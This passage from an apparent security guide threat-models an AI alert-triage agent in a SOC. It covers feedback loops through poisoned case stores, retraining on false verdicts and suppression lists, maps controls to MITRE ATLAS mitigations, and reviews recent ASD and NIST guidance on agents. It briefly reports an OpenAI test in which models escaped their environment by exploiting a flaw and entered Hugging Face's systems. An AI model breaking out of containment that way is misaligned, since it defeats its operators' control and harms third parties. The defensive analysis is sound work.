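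| Suppression list | Repeated false alarms lead an analyst to suppress a pattern (AML.T0046) | Entries have no expiry date or second check (no close match) | The SIEM raises no alert for a real attack (ATT&CK Defense Impairment) |
| Response actions | False evidence leads to an action, whose record later counts as evidence (AML.T0053) | The tool can act on evidence that outsiders create (OWASP LLM list, excessive agency) | Innocent employees repeatedly lose access (ATT&CK Impact) |

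### What each control cuts, and what it costs

The SOC needs controls that break a feedback loop as well as controls that only help it notice or repair the damage. The table matches each control to the closest mitigation in MITRE ATLAS.

| Control | Effect on the loops | Main cost | Closest ATLAS mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording where data came from | Cuts none, but shows what a false case influenced | 50,000 short log entries a day | AI Telemetry Logging (AML.M0024), Maintain AI Dataset Provenance (AML.M0025) |
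| Delaying reuse | Slows the stored-case loop | Fewer recent precedents | Memory Hardening (AML.M0031) |
| Training only on confirmed verdicts | Cuts the retraining loop | Far fewer labels | Sanitize Training Data (AML.M0007) |
| Fixed test set | Cuts none, but can reveal a damaged scoring model | Time to build and update it | Validate AI Model (AML.M0008) |
| Random rechecks | Cut little, but estimate the number of errors | About 17 hours of work a day | No close match |
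| Rollback | Repairs stored cases and the scoring model | Loss of good data saved since the last clean copy | Memory Hardening (AML.M0031), for the cases |
| Limits on actions | Weaken the response loop | Slower response to some real attacks | Permission controls (AML.M0026 and M0028), limits after untrusted data (AML.M0030) |
| Expiry dates on suppressions | Limit how long the suppression loop lasts | Some false alarms return | No close match |

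Memory Hardening is the most relevant ATLAS mitigation. It covers how an agent's lasting data is created, changed, isolated, audited and recovered, and it includes "agent-managed experience stores". The example tool's case store fits that description well.

**Delaying reuse.** Suppose the tool can't retrieve a new case for seven days. If each error eventually caused 0.9 more, 100 initial errors would grow to about 410 in four weeks. Without the delay, the total could approach 1,000 in the same time. But the delay only postpones the problem unless somebody finds the errors during those seven days. It is also most harmful at the start of a new attack, when the tool most needs that morning's cases. The SOC could reduce this harm by making analyst-confirmed cases available immediately.

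A simpler option is to mark unconfirmed cases in the prompt and tell the model to give them less weight. This may help, but it depends on the model following that instruction, and nccdavid warns that developers can't rely on models to control their own behavior.

If the tool closed every alert, training only on confirmed verdicts would leave the SOC with just the 6,000 labels a month that analysts recheck. If one alert in 200 were a real attack, only about 30 of those labels would be attacks. The SOC could add the doubtful alerts that analysts had judged and keep confirmed labels from earlier months.

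The smaller set is still safer, because few of an attacker's false verdicts would reach it and the analysts would probably correct the ones that did. The analysts should give their own verdict before they see the tool's, since otherwise they may agree with it without checking.

**A fixed test set.** The SOC should test each newly trained scoring model on alerts with known answers before using it. The tool must never write to this set, or its mistakes could become the standard it is judged by. The set should include several attacks on each important account, because a general test may miss a targeted error. People should choose and label new examples as attackers change their methods.

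Sending test alerts through the live tool creates another problem, because the tool stores its verdicts on them as past cases. The SOC should tag these cases and delete them after testing.

**Random rechecks.** Rechecking 200 cases a day at five minutes each takes almost 17 hours of work a day. Doubling the rate would double that time and still leave 96% of closed cases unchecked. It might be better for the SOC to keep the random 2%, which an attacker can't predict, and also review the 50 cases that the tool retrieved most often that week. The extra review would add about four hours a week and cover the cases with the most influence.

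Rolling the case store back ten days would discard 100,000 cases, most of them correct. Records of which cases informed each verdict allow a more precise repair, because analysts can review only the verdicts that a false case may have influenced. The tool retrieves each case about five times on average, so a false case could influence five verdicts directly, and those could influence 25 more. After four rounds, the total could reach 780 verdicts, which would take analysts 65 hours to review.

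The SOC could instead rerun those alerts without the false case and send analysts only the ones whose verdict changes. Rerunning all 780 would take about 3 million tokens, well within the tool's spare capacity of 20 million a day. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent can respond differently to identical prompts, so the SOC should run each alert several times before concluding that the false case caused a change.

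**Limits on actions.** The permission levels described in the section on excessive agency reduce the number of wrong actions, but a permitted action can still leave a misleading record. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker misuses a purchasing agent, and the logs look legitimate because the agent acted under its own trusted identity. The example tool should record that it disabled the account, along with the original evidence. It shouldn't count its own earlier action as evidence of a new compromise.

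The same guide suggests having agents check each other's outputs. This helps only if they don't rely on the same past cases.

### Measuring whether the threat model works

A threat model can look complete and still fail during an attack. The most useful test is to plant a known error and measure how long the SOC takes to find it and remove its effects.

**Time to find** an error depends on how many the attacker causes. If an attacker causes five wrong closures a day and analysts recheck 2%, the SOC has an even chance of finding one within about seven days. With one wrong closure a day, it takes about 34 days to reach the same chance, and by then the SOC will have retrained the scoring model on some of the wrong closures. Both estimates assume that analysts recognise every error they recheck.

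**Time to remove** should run until every effect is gone, including any later verdicts and any retrained model. Measuring only until someone deletes the case would make removal look much faster than it is.

The SOC can use these two times to judge its delay on reuse. If finding and removing an error takes five days in total, a seven-day delay will usually stop the tool from retrieving it. If it takes 20 days, the SOC needs a longer delay or a faster way to find errors.

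The exercise should also count how many later verdicts used the planted error, which shows how far a real error could spread. It is safest to run the exercise on a copy of the tool, because a false case in the live store could lead the tool to close a real alert.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, but sets no target times. A SOC will have to set its own targets and see whether its measured times improve from one exercise to the next.

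### Official guidance on agents

Most government guidance on agents is very recent. In January 2026, NIST (2026) was still asking the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, which it said might be vulnerable to hijacking and backdoor attacks.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners followed in May with the guide that recommends STPA. It advises organisations to base their threat models on up-to-date lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's, but warns that such lists may miss some attacks specific to agents. Both ATLAS and OWASP's list miss feedback loops.

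The guide also advises using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The example tool goes beyond that limit because it reads private logs and can disable accounts. A SOC that followed the advice strictly would limit the tool to recommendations and perhaps not give it private logs.

In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) was more positive about agents in security work, saying they could become a "force multiplier" for defenders. It still recommended starting with lower-risk uses, requiring approval for high-impact actions and making sure people can review and reverse what an agent does. It was responding to an OpenAI test in which models left their test environment, partly by exploiting an unknown software flaw, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

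NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published their ten voluntary practices in October. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) describes them as covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The agencies' document refers to "super intelligence" agents, but its definition covers any AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

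NIST, NSA and CISA recommend several practices for agents that also suit a SOC's own tools. These include giving agents only the access they need, limiting their network connections to an approved list where possible, and building a way to stop them quickly. The agencies also advise verifying containment before an agent resumes work. For the example tool, that should include checking the case store for false cases, because any left there would restart the loop.

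The document's definition of a "control incident" excludes most feedback-loop attacks because it covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed. Under a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor count as instructed, so they can't be the primary cause of a control incident. A loop that began with the tool's own mistake might qualify, but only if the tool also broke a rule or got around a control. A SOC should therefore handle feedback-loop attacks under its ordinary incident plan and borrow whichever of the document's practices help.

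Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance does tell agent operators to coordinate with affected parties and give outsiders a way to report incidents, but its practices are voluntary and written mainly for operators. A SOC could be a victim as well as an operator, for instance if another company's agent broke into its network, so its threat model should cover both roles.

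### When the threat model goes out of date

The main practical objection to this work is that the security tool will soon change, a drift that Leath and Huang call "the real enemy". A developer might connect a new tool, edit the model's instructions or add another kind of memory, and any of these changes could create a loop that the original diagram doesn't show.

Leath and Huang propose checking the threat model whenever the code changes. TITO compares each proposed change with the existing version and lists only the threats that are new or different, so developers don't have to reread old warnings. It can also block a change that introduces a critical threat. Leath and Huang report that teams using this approach add more checks of their own, but give no figures.

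This works well for changes in code. A SOC could require a new row in the loop table for any change that lets the tool write to something it also reads, directly or indirectly. But a code scanner won't detect when an analyst suppresses a pattern, a vendor updates its model, or a team starts training on data it previously only stored. Each loop therefore needs a named owner who reviews its row on a fixed date and after any such change.

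The framework identifiers will probably go out of date first. The SOC can postpone updating them if it has to, but it should correct the arrows as soon as the tool changes.
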